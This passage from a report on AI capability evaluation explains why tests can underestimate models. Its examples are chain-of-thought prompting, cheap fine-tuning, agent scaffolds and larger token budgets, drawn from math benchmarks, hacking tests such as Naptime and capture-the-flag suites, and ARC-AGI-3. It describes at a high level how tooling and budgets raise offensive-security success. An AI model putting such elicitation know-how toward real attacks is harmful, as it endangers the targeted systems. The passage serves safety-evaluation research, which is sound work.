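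Whichever side is right, the result gives little support to an inability argument. Ma and Anand also report that a handful of examples is enough to teach a combination, provided that the model can't use a shortcut to avoid combining the skills. That would make the ability easy to add. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found that RL alone left accuracy on sets of four string functions below 3%. A short warm-up on worked combinations raised it to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%, with half as much training text as the failed attempt. RL alone failed because it needs some successes to reinforce, and without the warm-up there were almost none. A tester who tried only RL would have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

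Developers have commercial reasons to train models to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends favouring multi-step tasks over drills in single skills, because useful work, such as using several software tools in sequence, depends on joining the steps.

### Models that have the parts but fail at the whole

Without that training, models can fail at tasks even when they can do the parts. An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD* (Scaffolded Task Design), developed a way to find where this happens. A larger model splits a problem into steps and solves each one. If the model under test fails the whole problem, the researchers give it the answer to the first step, then the first two, and so on, until it succeeds or only the last step remains. The "scaffolding" is these hints, not software. They tested six models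 with 2 to 8 billion parameters on problems about dates and times, school mathematics and harder mathematics.

Arithmetic with durations was one of the models' better skills on the date problems, with 42% to 71% correct when tested alone, but it was among the most frequent obstacles to solving whole problems. On some problems about finding meeting times, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose to 22% when it was given the overlaps between schedules, and to 44% when it was also given the number of available slots. An and colleagues conclude that tests of isolated skills systematically overestimate what a model can do.

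Their own figures suggest that testing skills separately can also underestimate a model's capability. The six models scored only 11% to 29% when asked separately to extract quantities from a text, one of the ten most frequent skills in the school mathematics set, yet they solved 78% to 94% of the whole problems. One type of date problem has five steps, and multiplying Qwen2.5-7B's separate scores for those steps, as in the p^k calculation, gives a predicted success rate of about 17%. The model solved 67% of these problems without hints. The date problems may have been unusually easy, since the separate scores are averages over many problems, or a step may be harder to understand out of context. Underestimating capability is the more worrying error for an inability argument, because a tester who used quantity extraction as a proxy task would have wrongly expected the models to fail at school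 mathematics.

All six models are small, so the failures An and colleagues found may not occur in the strongest systems. Averages can also hide a pattern in the failures. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) followed a model learning Countdown and found that it mastered calculations that split evenly into parts earlier than long, lopsided ones. Some lopsided calculations stayed unreliable even when they needed no more levels of calculation than evenly split ones.

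### Testing the combination itself

If a model passes a separate test of every skill that a harm requires, the developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm only by claiming that it cannot combine those skills. That claim needs its own tests. Random sampling, as in Skill-Mix, can estimate a model's average success rate, but it gives only a weak upper bound on the share of combinations the model can perform. A model that fails 100 randomly chosen combinations could still, at 95% confidence, succeed on about 3% of all combinations. With 100 skills, that is more than two million sets of five. Attackers do not choose combinations at random, so the developer also has to test the particular ones that its risk models identify, ideally after training the model to combine skills on other tasks.

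Even if thorough tests show that a model fails to combine skills, that may not protect anyone if a person can combine them instead. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that success depends on recognising that a task is a combination and matching each skill to the right step. A user with a plan can do both, giving the model one step at a time and feeding each result into the next. The developer would then have to show that the people it is worried about could not make such a plan.

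## Step-by-step reasoning found in models after their release

Users do not always need to supply the plan. In 2022, two groups of researchers showed that large language models can solve many more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps before the answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It worked without any change to the model's parameters, even on GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020.

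### Asking for the steps

The first group, Wei, Wang and colleagues, posted *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* in January 2022. At that time, researchers commonly tested models with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt gives several solved examples before the question. The group added a short written solution to each example. One of their questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the example before it showed only an answer, the model replied 27. When the example showed its steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

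Eight examples of this kind more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary examples. A tester who tried the method on a small model would therefore have had no reason to expect it to help a large one.

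Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models just needed to produce more text. They had two large models write a row of dots instead of reasoning before the answer, and the scores were about the same as with ordinary examples. Asking for the reasoning after the answer did not help either.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, May 2022) found that the examples were not necessary. The researchers added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then prompted it for a final answer. One GPT-3-family model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 word problems that take several calculations, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

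The exact wording of the prompt made a large difference. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5% on MultiArith, and a remark about the beautiful day gave 13.1%. In November 2022, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* reported that an automated search had found a better prompt than "Let's think step by step", raising scores to 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K.

### What the original GPT-3 gained

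The model behind these figures was not the GPT-3 of 2020. It was text-davinci-002, a later model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, using data collected up to June 2021. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original model, with 175 billion parameters, on MultiArith:

| Prompt | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3% | 17.7% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 78.7% |
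| Eight examples with answers only | 8.1% | 33.8% |
| Eight examples with steps | 44.3% | 93.0% |

The added sentence raised the original model's score by about 16 percentage points and the later model's by 61, so the headline result depended on OpenAI's further training as well as on the prompt. OpenAI had published little about that training, so it is hard to say why the later model gained so much more.

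The results for the original GPT-3 are more relevant to an inability argument, because only the prompt changed. MultiArith dates from 2015, so a tester could have used it when GPT-3 came out. With the usual prompts, the tester would have reported a score of at most 8%. The same model could score 44% with a different prompt, but nobody published that prompt until about two years later.

The method does not help on every task or with every model. On CommonsenseQA, the added sentence lowered text-davinci-002's score from 68.8% to 64.6%. The smaller versions of the original GPT-3 stayed below 3% on MultiArith with or without it.

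### A thousand examples

Developers soon began to train models to reason at length instead of relying on users to ask for it. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned to do this through large-scale reinforcement learning. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) showed that outsiders could add much of this ability to a published model very cheaply.

They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They selected 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,029, favouring varied questions that two Qwen models had failed to answer. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, a stronger model, wrote out the reasoning for each. Fine-tuning Qwen on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

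The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 competition problems for secondary school students. The original model solved 8 problems (26.7%), and the fine-tuned model solved 15 (50.0%). The researchers then used a technique they call budget forcing. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, their software blocked the marker that ends the reasoning and inserted the word "Wait", which often led the model to find and correct a mistake. With budget forcing, the fine-tuned model solved 17 problems (56.7%). The gains levelled off at about six insertions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

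The result depended heavily on the choice of examples. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 questions at random, the fine-tuned model scored 36.7% on the AIME. When they picked them only for variety, it scored 26.7%, the same as the original model. A tester who had tried only the varied set might have concluded that fine-tuning could not bring out any more ability.

### Contamination, weak baselines and copying

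These gains could also have come from test questions appearing in the training data, from artificially low starting scores, or, in the case of s1, from Qwen learning the ability from Gemini.

Contamination is a poor explanation of the 2022 results. MultiArith had been public for years, but memorised answers should have helped with the ordinary prompt too, and adding irrelevant sentences did not improve scores. Kojima and colleagues also created a new test in which the model had to join the last letters of four randomly chosen names. The added sentence raised text-davinci-002's score on it from 0.2% to 57.6%.

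Contamination is harder to rule out for s1. Students sat the AIME in early 2024, before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the problems may have been in Qwen's original training data. Muennighoff and colleagues removed fine-tuning examples that shared eight-word sequences with the test questions, but that check can miss reworded problems, and it didn't cover Qwen's original training data. Fine-tuning could have made memorised solutions easier to retrieve, which would account for part of the gain.

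Weak baselines explain some of the results. On a coin-flip task, text-davinci-002 scored 12.8% without reasoning and 91.4% with it. But when Kojima's team changed the phrase that asked for the final answer, the score without reasoning rose to 53.8%, roughly what guessing would give. About half the apparent gain therefore came from poor wording. On MultiArith, the same change raised the score without reasoning only to 22.7%, so most of the improvement remained.

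To make the comparison fairer, the s1 team sampled up to 64 answers from the original Qwen and took the most common one, but this still did not match the fine-tuned model. The test had only 30 problems, so the two extra correct answers from budget forcing could be luck. The evidence is stronger that fine-tuning and budget forcing together help, because the score also rose from 84% to 93% on a separate set of 500 competition problems.

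Copying cannot explain Kojima's result, because the added sentence contains no mathematics, but it could well explain s1's. Gemini scored 60.0% on the AIME, only one problem more than the fine-tuned Qwen, and the team says that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) was probably effective. But the team also suspects that Qwen had already learned to reason from its original training text and that the examples only activated this ability. Two results fit this view. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no clear improvement over training on 1,000, and the team's automated grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, so Qwen may have learned more from their form than their content. However, because Gemini wrote all the reasoning in the examples, the experiment cannot distinguish activation from copying.

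The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous fails under either explanation, but which one is correct matters for predicting how much a model might improve. If fine-tuning activates hidden ability, even the most advanced model may have some that hasn't been activated. If fine-tuning copies ability from a stronger model, the improvement depends on access to one. No stronger model exists when the most advanced model is released, but one may exist a year later.

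### The compute-equivalent gain

To decide how much improvement to allow for, a developer needs a way to compare very different methods. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, propose the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with computation C reaches score p\* once someone has enhanced it. If an unenhanced model would need computation C′ to reach p\*, then

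compute-equivalent gain = C′/C.

One estimate of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting uses Google's PaLM models. Adding step-by-step worked examples to the prompt improved the 62-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K by more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter model did. Google trained both models on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 9 times as much computation to train. The estimate therefore treats the prompting as equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training computation.

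Davidson and colleagues made such estimates from published results for a range of methods, including these:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | about 9 on several benchmarks | none | up to 10 times higher |
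| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |

The methods they studied also include giving models tools. Most had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The largest, over 3,900, came from training a model to follow instructions. They consider this figure too optimistic because the test measured exactly what the training had rewarded. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

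The individual estimates are rough. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made it weaker than its computation should have made it and inflated the figure of 9. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models from Anthropic, they found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks, perhaps partly because few of the benchmarks were mathematical. The eighth was a set of algebra problems. Reasoning raised the larger model's score on it by more than 10 points, but the ratio was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

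The gain can also change with the size of the model. In Kojima's experiments, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the 62-billion-parameter PaLM only to 10.5% on GSM8K, below the 12.5% that the 540-billion-parameter model scored without it. By this measure, the sentence helped less than a ninefold increase in computation. It raised the 540-billion-parameter model to 43.0%, but there was no larger PaLM to compare it with, so the equivalent increase in computation at that size is unknown. Any developer releasing its largest model has the same problem and would have to extrapolate C′.

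### How much margin to leave

Suppose a model was trained with computation C, and an unenhanced model of the same kind would become dangerous at training computation D. An argument made on release day that the model is too weak to be dangerous will remain valid only if D/C is larger than the combined gain from everything people discover while the model is in use.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that cheap enhancements can match a 10- to 100-fold increase in training computation. By the estimates they cite, GPT-4 took about 65 times as much computation as GPT-3. To leave a margin of that size in 2020, OpenAI would have had to argue that even a GPT-4-scale model would be too weak to cause the harm. This standard may be too strict, since most enhancements help with a narrow range of tasks, while extra training helps with nearly all of them. If the lower estimates of 1.2 to 2 are right, a much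 smaller margin would be enough. But a factor of 10 can matter a great deal where scores are about to climb. On three-digit addition, an enhancement with a gain of 14 would, by definition, have raised the score as much as moving from the second-largest GPT-3 model to the largest.

Users can also combine methods. On GSM8K, the largest PaLM model's score rose from 12.5% to 43.0% with the added sentence, and to 70.1% when the researchers also took the most common answer out of 40. Davidson and colleagues expect the combined gain to be smaller than the product of the separate gains, but had too little data to estimate how much smaller.

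Estimates from 2023 may not apply to current models, because developers now train models to reason before releasing them. Their scores at release already include much of what chain-of-thought prompting used to add, though other methods may still bring large gains. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) leaves open whether budget forcing would work better on models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

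Developers can build a safety margin into the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and considered the warning threshold reached if it passed half the tasks. The original GPT-3 shows that even a low pass mark can be too high. If multi-step arithmetic had been the dangerous ability and the pass mark had been 10%, GPT-3 would have fallen below it with ordinary prompts, which scored 3.3% or 8.1%, but it later reached 44.3%.

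Clymer and colleagues suggest also testing models on much easier versions of the task. This would have given better warning, at least for text-davinci-002. Without written reasoning, the model solved only 17.7% of the multi-step problems in MultiArith, but it solved 74.6% and 72.2% on two sets of simpler problems that do not need several steps.

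## Hacking tests and ARC-AGI-3: scores that changed with the software around the model

The gains in mathematics came from a new prompt, fine-tuning or longer reasoning. Results from two hacking tests and a set of puzzle games show how much a score can also change when only the scaffold is different.

### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a collection of security tests for language models. In its buffer-overflow tests, a small program has a flaw that lets overlong input spill into neighbouring memory. The model must find an input that uses this flaw to make the program print a score it could not normally reach. GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, scored 0.05 out of 1. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence against it.

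Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the test unrealistically hard. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single string, without first writing out any reasoning. Human researchers form a guess, test it and revise it many times. Glazunov and Brand therefore built a scaffold called Naptime, which gave the model a code browser, a way to run short Python scripts, and a debugger, which pauses a running program for inspection. The model could take up to 16 steps per attempt, and the software checked its answers automatically.

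They ran both versions of the buffer-overflow test:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00 through a combination of tools and extra attempts. Extra attempts alone raised it only to 0.20, all from partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected that approach to level off at about 0.50. With the tools, the model scored 0.71 on its first attempt. Glazunov and Brand used GPT-4 Turbo throughout, so none of the increase came from a newer model.

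The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Meta did not mention in its prompt that the model had to exploit a flaw, and Glazunov and Brand at first left this out too. When they added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with Naptime rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

The gains were smaller in a second group of tests, in which the model has to crash a program by corrupting its memory. With 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 without Naptime and 0.55 with it. Glazunov and Brand measured both scores with the same crash detector, after removing an unintended, easy way to crash some of the programs. Before they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts, compared with 0.16 in Meta's paper, which used a less sensitive detector.

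Glazunov and Brand thought that the models still needed substantial progress before they could make a difference to the team's daily work. Every test program was certain to contain a flaw, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look. Meta's conclusion about real hacking may therefore have been correct in 2024, but a score of 0.05 was poor evidence for it. Naptime's successor, built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, later found a previously unreported flaw in the database software SQLite, as Willison notes in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*.

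### InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF consists of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for secondary school students. *InterCode* (2023), the paper that introduced it, describes them as trial-and-error tasks that people and AI agents can rarely complete in a single attempt. In the original tests, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100.

In 2024, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities on 81 of the tasks, and they solved 24 (29%). *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) notes that even Gemini Ultra, the largest version, only marginally beat an openly published model from Salesforce. Later that year, an agent called EnIGMA, which gave a language model interactive hacking tools, solved 72 of 100. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, reported solving 81 of 85 (95%) with a simpler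 scaffold than EnIGMA's (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024).

These scores are not strictly comparable because the teams used different models and left out different tasks. Palisade excluded 15 tasks, most of which needed online resources that were no longer available. If these tasks had counted as failures, its agent would have scored 81%.

Nobody has published a result for Gemini 1.0 in Palisade's scaffold, so there is no exact way to divide the rise from 29% to 95% between models and scaffolds. But Turtayev and colleagues also tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in several scaffolds on the same 85 tasks:

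| Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Plain scaffold, one attempt | 30% |
| Plain scaffold, ten attempts | 50% |
| ReAct | 83% |
| ReAct with a planning step, five attempts | 92% |
| The same, with o1-preview as planner | 95% |

In ReAct, the model writes a thought before each action and then reads the result. Palisade's scaffold also let the model see its full history, gave it more turns and came with more software installed. These changes and the extra attempts raised GPT-4o's score by 62 percentage points. When a stronger model, o1-preview, did the planning, only two more tasks were solved.

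Changing the model mattered less. On the plain scaffold with one attempt, o1-preview solved 57% of the tasks, 27 points more than GPT-4o. The older GPT-4 solved 47%, so a tester who used only that scaffold would have concluded that GPT-4o was worse at hacking than GPT-4.

Several improvements to the scaffold contributed to the gain. When Turtayev and colleagues removed features from their best version one at a time, it solved three fewer tasks without the planning step, three fewer without the extra software, and eight fewer without the feature that kept the model's commands in a valid format. A tester who missed one of these improvements would still have come close to the best score, but missing all of them would have reduced the score to about half.

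The agents may have solved some tasks by recalling memorized answers. They occasionally submitted the answer to a different task, which suggests that the training data contained parts of the test. When Palisade asked an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right, seven of them so quickly that they were probably easy to guess. This check could miss answers that a model recalls only while working on the task, but memorized answers would have to account for far more than nine tasks to explain the improvement.

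### Improving an agent for less than $36

Palisade's researchers improved their agent over several weeks. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much an attacker could gain with a small budget and no outside help. The Princeton-led team used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, and allowed 8 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, which would cost less than $36 to rent. The attacker could not consult an expert or a stronger model, and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded.

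The team tried five ways of spending the budget:

- making more attempts at each task;
- allowing more steps per attempt;
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure;
- fine-tuning the model on its own successes;
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow.

On 36 InterCode-CTF tasks held back for testing, the unmodified agent had an average success rate of 0.58 on a single attempt. Rewriting the instructions, the best method within the budget, raised this by more than 40%, to above 0.81.

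Fine-tuning on just 33 successful attempts, all on other tasks, improved performance on the test tasks. Because the model had produced these examples itself, it cannot have copied the ability from a stronger model, as Qwen may have done in the s1 experiment. Training on them for twice as long made the model's attempts less varied, so it gained less from repeated tries.

The 40% figure applies when an attacker can start again after a failure, for example when studying a copy of a program on their own computer. A login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords does not allow this. There the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which the team found took more computation for smaller gains. A developer could reasonably make a stronger inability argument about such attacks, unless the attacker can build a realistic copy of the target to practise on.

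### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The cleanest comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that don't involve hacking. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, made the games. The games have no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

In September 2026, the foundation ran OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses on the same unpublished games. It released both sets of results on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

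| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model must write notes on anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

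The best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is still 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high. Extra computation does not explain the gap, since the 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098.

OpenAI had already described the likely cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in high scores,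 but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the explanation.

The dispute is over which score measures the model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, says the official leaderboard should measure a model's general intelligence, not the human ingenuity that went into a system built for the test. Results reported by The Decoder support this concern. A hand-crafted harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one.

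The Provider Adapter is different because its features were not made for the games. In response to OpenAI's July results, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to all of a provider's customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He conceded that accepting these settings could make comparisons between providers less equal.

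The news site TNW objects, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. It adds that many reports, including its own, compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement between models.

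ARC Prize now reports both results and says that they measure different things. A buyer comparing models from several companies may prefer the score from the Standard harness. A developer arguing that Astra is too weak to be dangerous would have to use the higher score, since users can turn on the same features. If ARC-AGI-3 had been a proxy task on which models scoring below 70% were judged safe, testing with the Standard harness would have cleared a model that could solve nearly every task with those features on.

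### Why unfamiliar tools help a general model

Unlike a chess engine, a language model can benefit from a debugger, because it was trained on text about debuggers and can follow a description of how to operate the one provided. Palisade's researchers chose which programs to install partly by looking at what the model had already tried to use. The model had learned about these tools before it had access to them, and a test without them could not measure how well it would use them.

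Tools can also take over steps that a model does badly. Glazunov and Brand give the example of converting a number into 32-bit binary, which a Python script does exactly but a language model may get wrong. A debugger lets the model see why an answer failed and correct it, which helps most in tasks with many steps. Preserved reasoning helps similarly, because the model can build on what it has already worked out instead of starting again.

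A model that can program can make tools for itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote code to check its predictions against what happened. A tester could not have listed these tools in advance, because Astra invented them during the game.

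Weaker models may be unable to use this freedom. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to request code, write a valid script, run the program and report the result in a single attempt. As with chain-of-thought prompting, testing a new scaffold on a small model may not show how much it will help a larger one.

### Model ability and system ability

A developer could object, sometimes correctly, that a high score with tools belongs to the whole system, since the debugger and the scripts did part of the work. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a range of harnesses, from those that carry out every critical step and have the model only fill in templates to those that leave all the decisions to the model. Strong and weak models get much the same score when they only fill in templates. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says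 where the harness falls in this range.

Naptime was not doing the work on its own. With 20 attempts, replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo under the original prompt raised the buffer-overflow score by 0.01. Giving GPT-3.5 Turbo the Naptime tools raised it by 0.02. Making both changes raised it by 0.81. Almost all of the gain required the stronger model and the tools together, so it makes little sense to assign one share to the model and another to the scaffold. (GPT-3.5 Turbo might have gained more if the prompt had told it to exploit a flaw.)

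An inability argument has to cover the whole system, because people, including attackers, will use the model with tools such as debuggers.

The objection is more persuasive when few people can supply the missing part. If only an expert could build the scaffold, and that expert could carry out the attack anyway, the model might add little risk. The Princeton-led team excluded outside knowledge from its experiments partly because it would have obscured how much the model itself contributed. But an expert has to build a scaffold only once, since other people can copy it after publication. Palisade used well-known methods, and any developer can turn on the features behind Astra's higher score. The Princeton-led team also notes that American liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications.

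### How close a good scaffold comes to the limit

Developers could respond by testing with a better harness, and some evidence suggests this would close most of the gap. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, finds that the best openly published harnesses come within about 2 to 4 points of the scores developers report for their own Claude and Gemini models on coding tests. It also finds that simple harnesses can do nearly as well as complicated ones. If these findings hold for dangerous tasks, a competent tester might get close to what an attacker could achieve with the same model.

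Other comparisons are less reassuring. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a difficult coding benchmark with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. NVIDIA claims that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from about 30% to 100%. The 100% is NVIDIA's own figure for the public games, which its engineers could study. But the baseline matches the 30.16% that ARC Prize verified on unpublished games in *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

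Developers also can't assume that stronger models will depend less on their scaffolds. Starace (2026) predicted in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that they would, but a controlled comparison on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, then showed the opposite on the harder questions. Anthropic's most capable model in the study gained the most from structured scaffolds, and its accuracy varied by as much as 28 points depending on the scaffold.

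Testers can look at why an agent failed, which helps to separate incidental failures from those caused by a lack of skill. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes varied the prompts and removed tools during hacking tasks. They also examined whether agents gave up, invented information or made tool calls that did not work.

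The Princeton-led team recommends that testers increase the number of attempts and steps until scores stop rising, and publish evidence that they have stopped. That would catch many easy improvements, but a model whose scores level off in one scaffold could still score higher in another. On the buffer-overflow tests, more attempts with the original prompt would probably not have revealed what GPT-4 Turbo could do with tools.

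## The UK AI Security Institute's study of test budgets

Testers used to need only a small budget to reach the point where scores stopped rising. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that most of the models in its tests levelled off far below their token limits, so a larger limit would mostly have made failed attempts longer. By March 2026 this was no longer true of hacking, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) account of its joint study with the security company Irregular. Recent models performed better with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Each doubling of AISI's token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

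An attacker could easily afford such budgets. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing costs more because a tester needs several runs on many tasks, while an attacker may need only one success.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined whether larger budgets also help models on tasks other than hacking. They first looked at how other testers set their limits and found that 42 of 61 published sources on the benchmarks they used gave no token limit. A reader of those 42 sources cannot tell whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because the tester stopped it too soon.

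### How they tested the models

The main experiment used six models: three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series (5, 5.2 and 5.4). The models attempted five benchmarks:

- FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems;
- Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from many academic subjects;
- TerminalBench, practical tasks at a computer's command line;
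- SWE-Bench Pro, changes to real software projects;
- HealthBench, medical questions with marking schemes written by doctors.

McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and for five models on a simulated network attack called The Last Ones. Altogether, the study includes 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026.

Each model made five attempts at every task under each condition, using one simple scaffold based on ReAct. The token limit for each attempt ranged from 5 million to 100 million, depending on the benchmark, and covered everything the model read and wrote. The scaffold condensed the accumulated text whenever it exceeded 130,000 tokens.

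Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, they received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right, and the attempt ended once it was. In the other, they received only confirmation that the answer had been saved, and the attempt also ended if another model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent. The hacking runs always included correctness feedback.

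### Capability as a curve

McFadyen and colleagues report a curve for each model instead of a single score. For each attempt i, they recorded κᵢ, the number of tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The score at budget t is the share of attempts that had succeeded by then:

S(t) = (number of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t) / (number of all attempts).

HealthBench gives partial credit, so its curve uses the average of the best scores. The curve cannot fall, because a later mistake does not cancel an earlier correct answer. A set of long runs shows what a tester would have seen with any smaller limit. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, similarly treats ability as a score that depends on how much money, time or text an agent may use.

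To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

Dividing by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3, rescales the gain to a tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers count a curve as flat if g is below 1 percentage point, which means that the score rose by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. This is a strict test. Each model made 355 attempts at the capture-the-flag tasks, so one attempt is worth 0.28 points, and a flat curve would mean that at most one attempt succeeded in the second half of its budget.

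### Where more tokens helped

The average gains below are measured from the usual budget to the largest one in the study. Where the usual budget is a range, they are measured from the top of that range.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) | Models still rising at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 of 6 with it |
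| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | most of the newer ones |
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6 of 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | none |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | some |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | not given | 50 million | not given | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | not given | 100 million | not given | 3 of 5 |

The results behind the two large averages differ widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues report averages of 11.9 ± 10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam and 11.7 ± 11.0 for FrontierMath.

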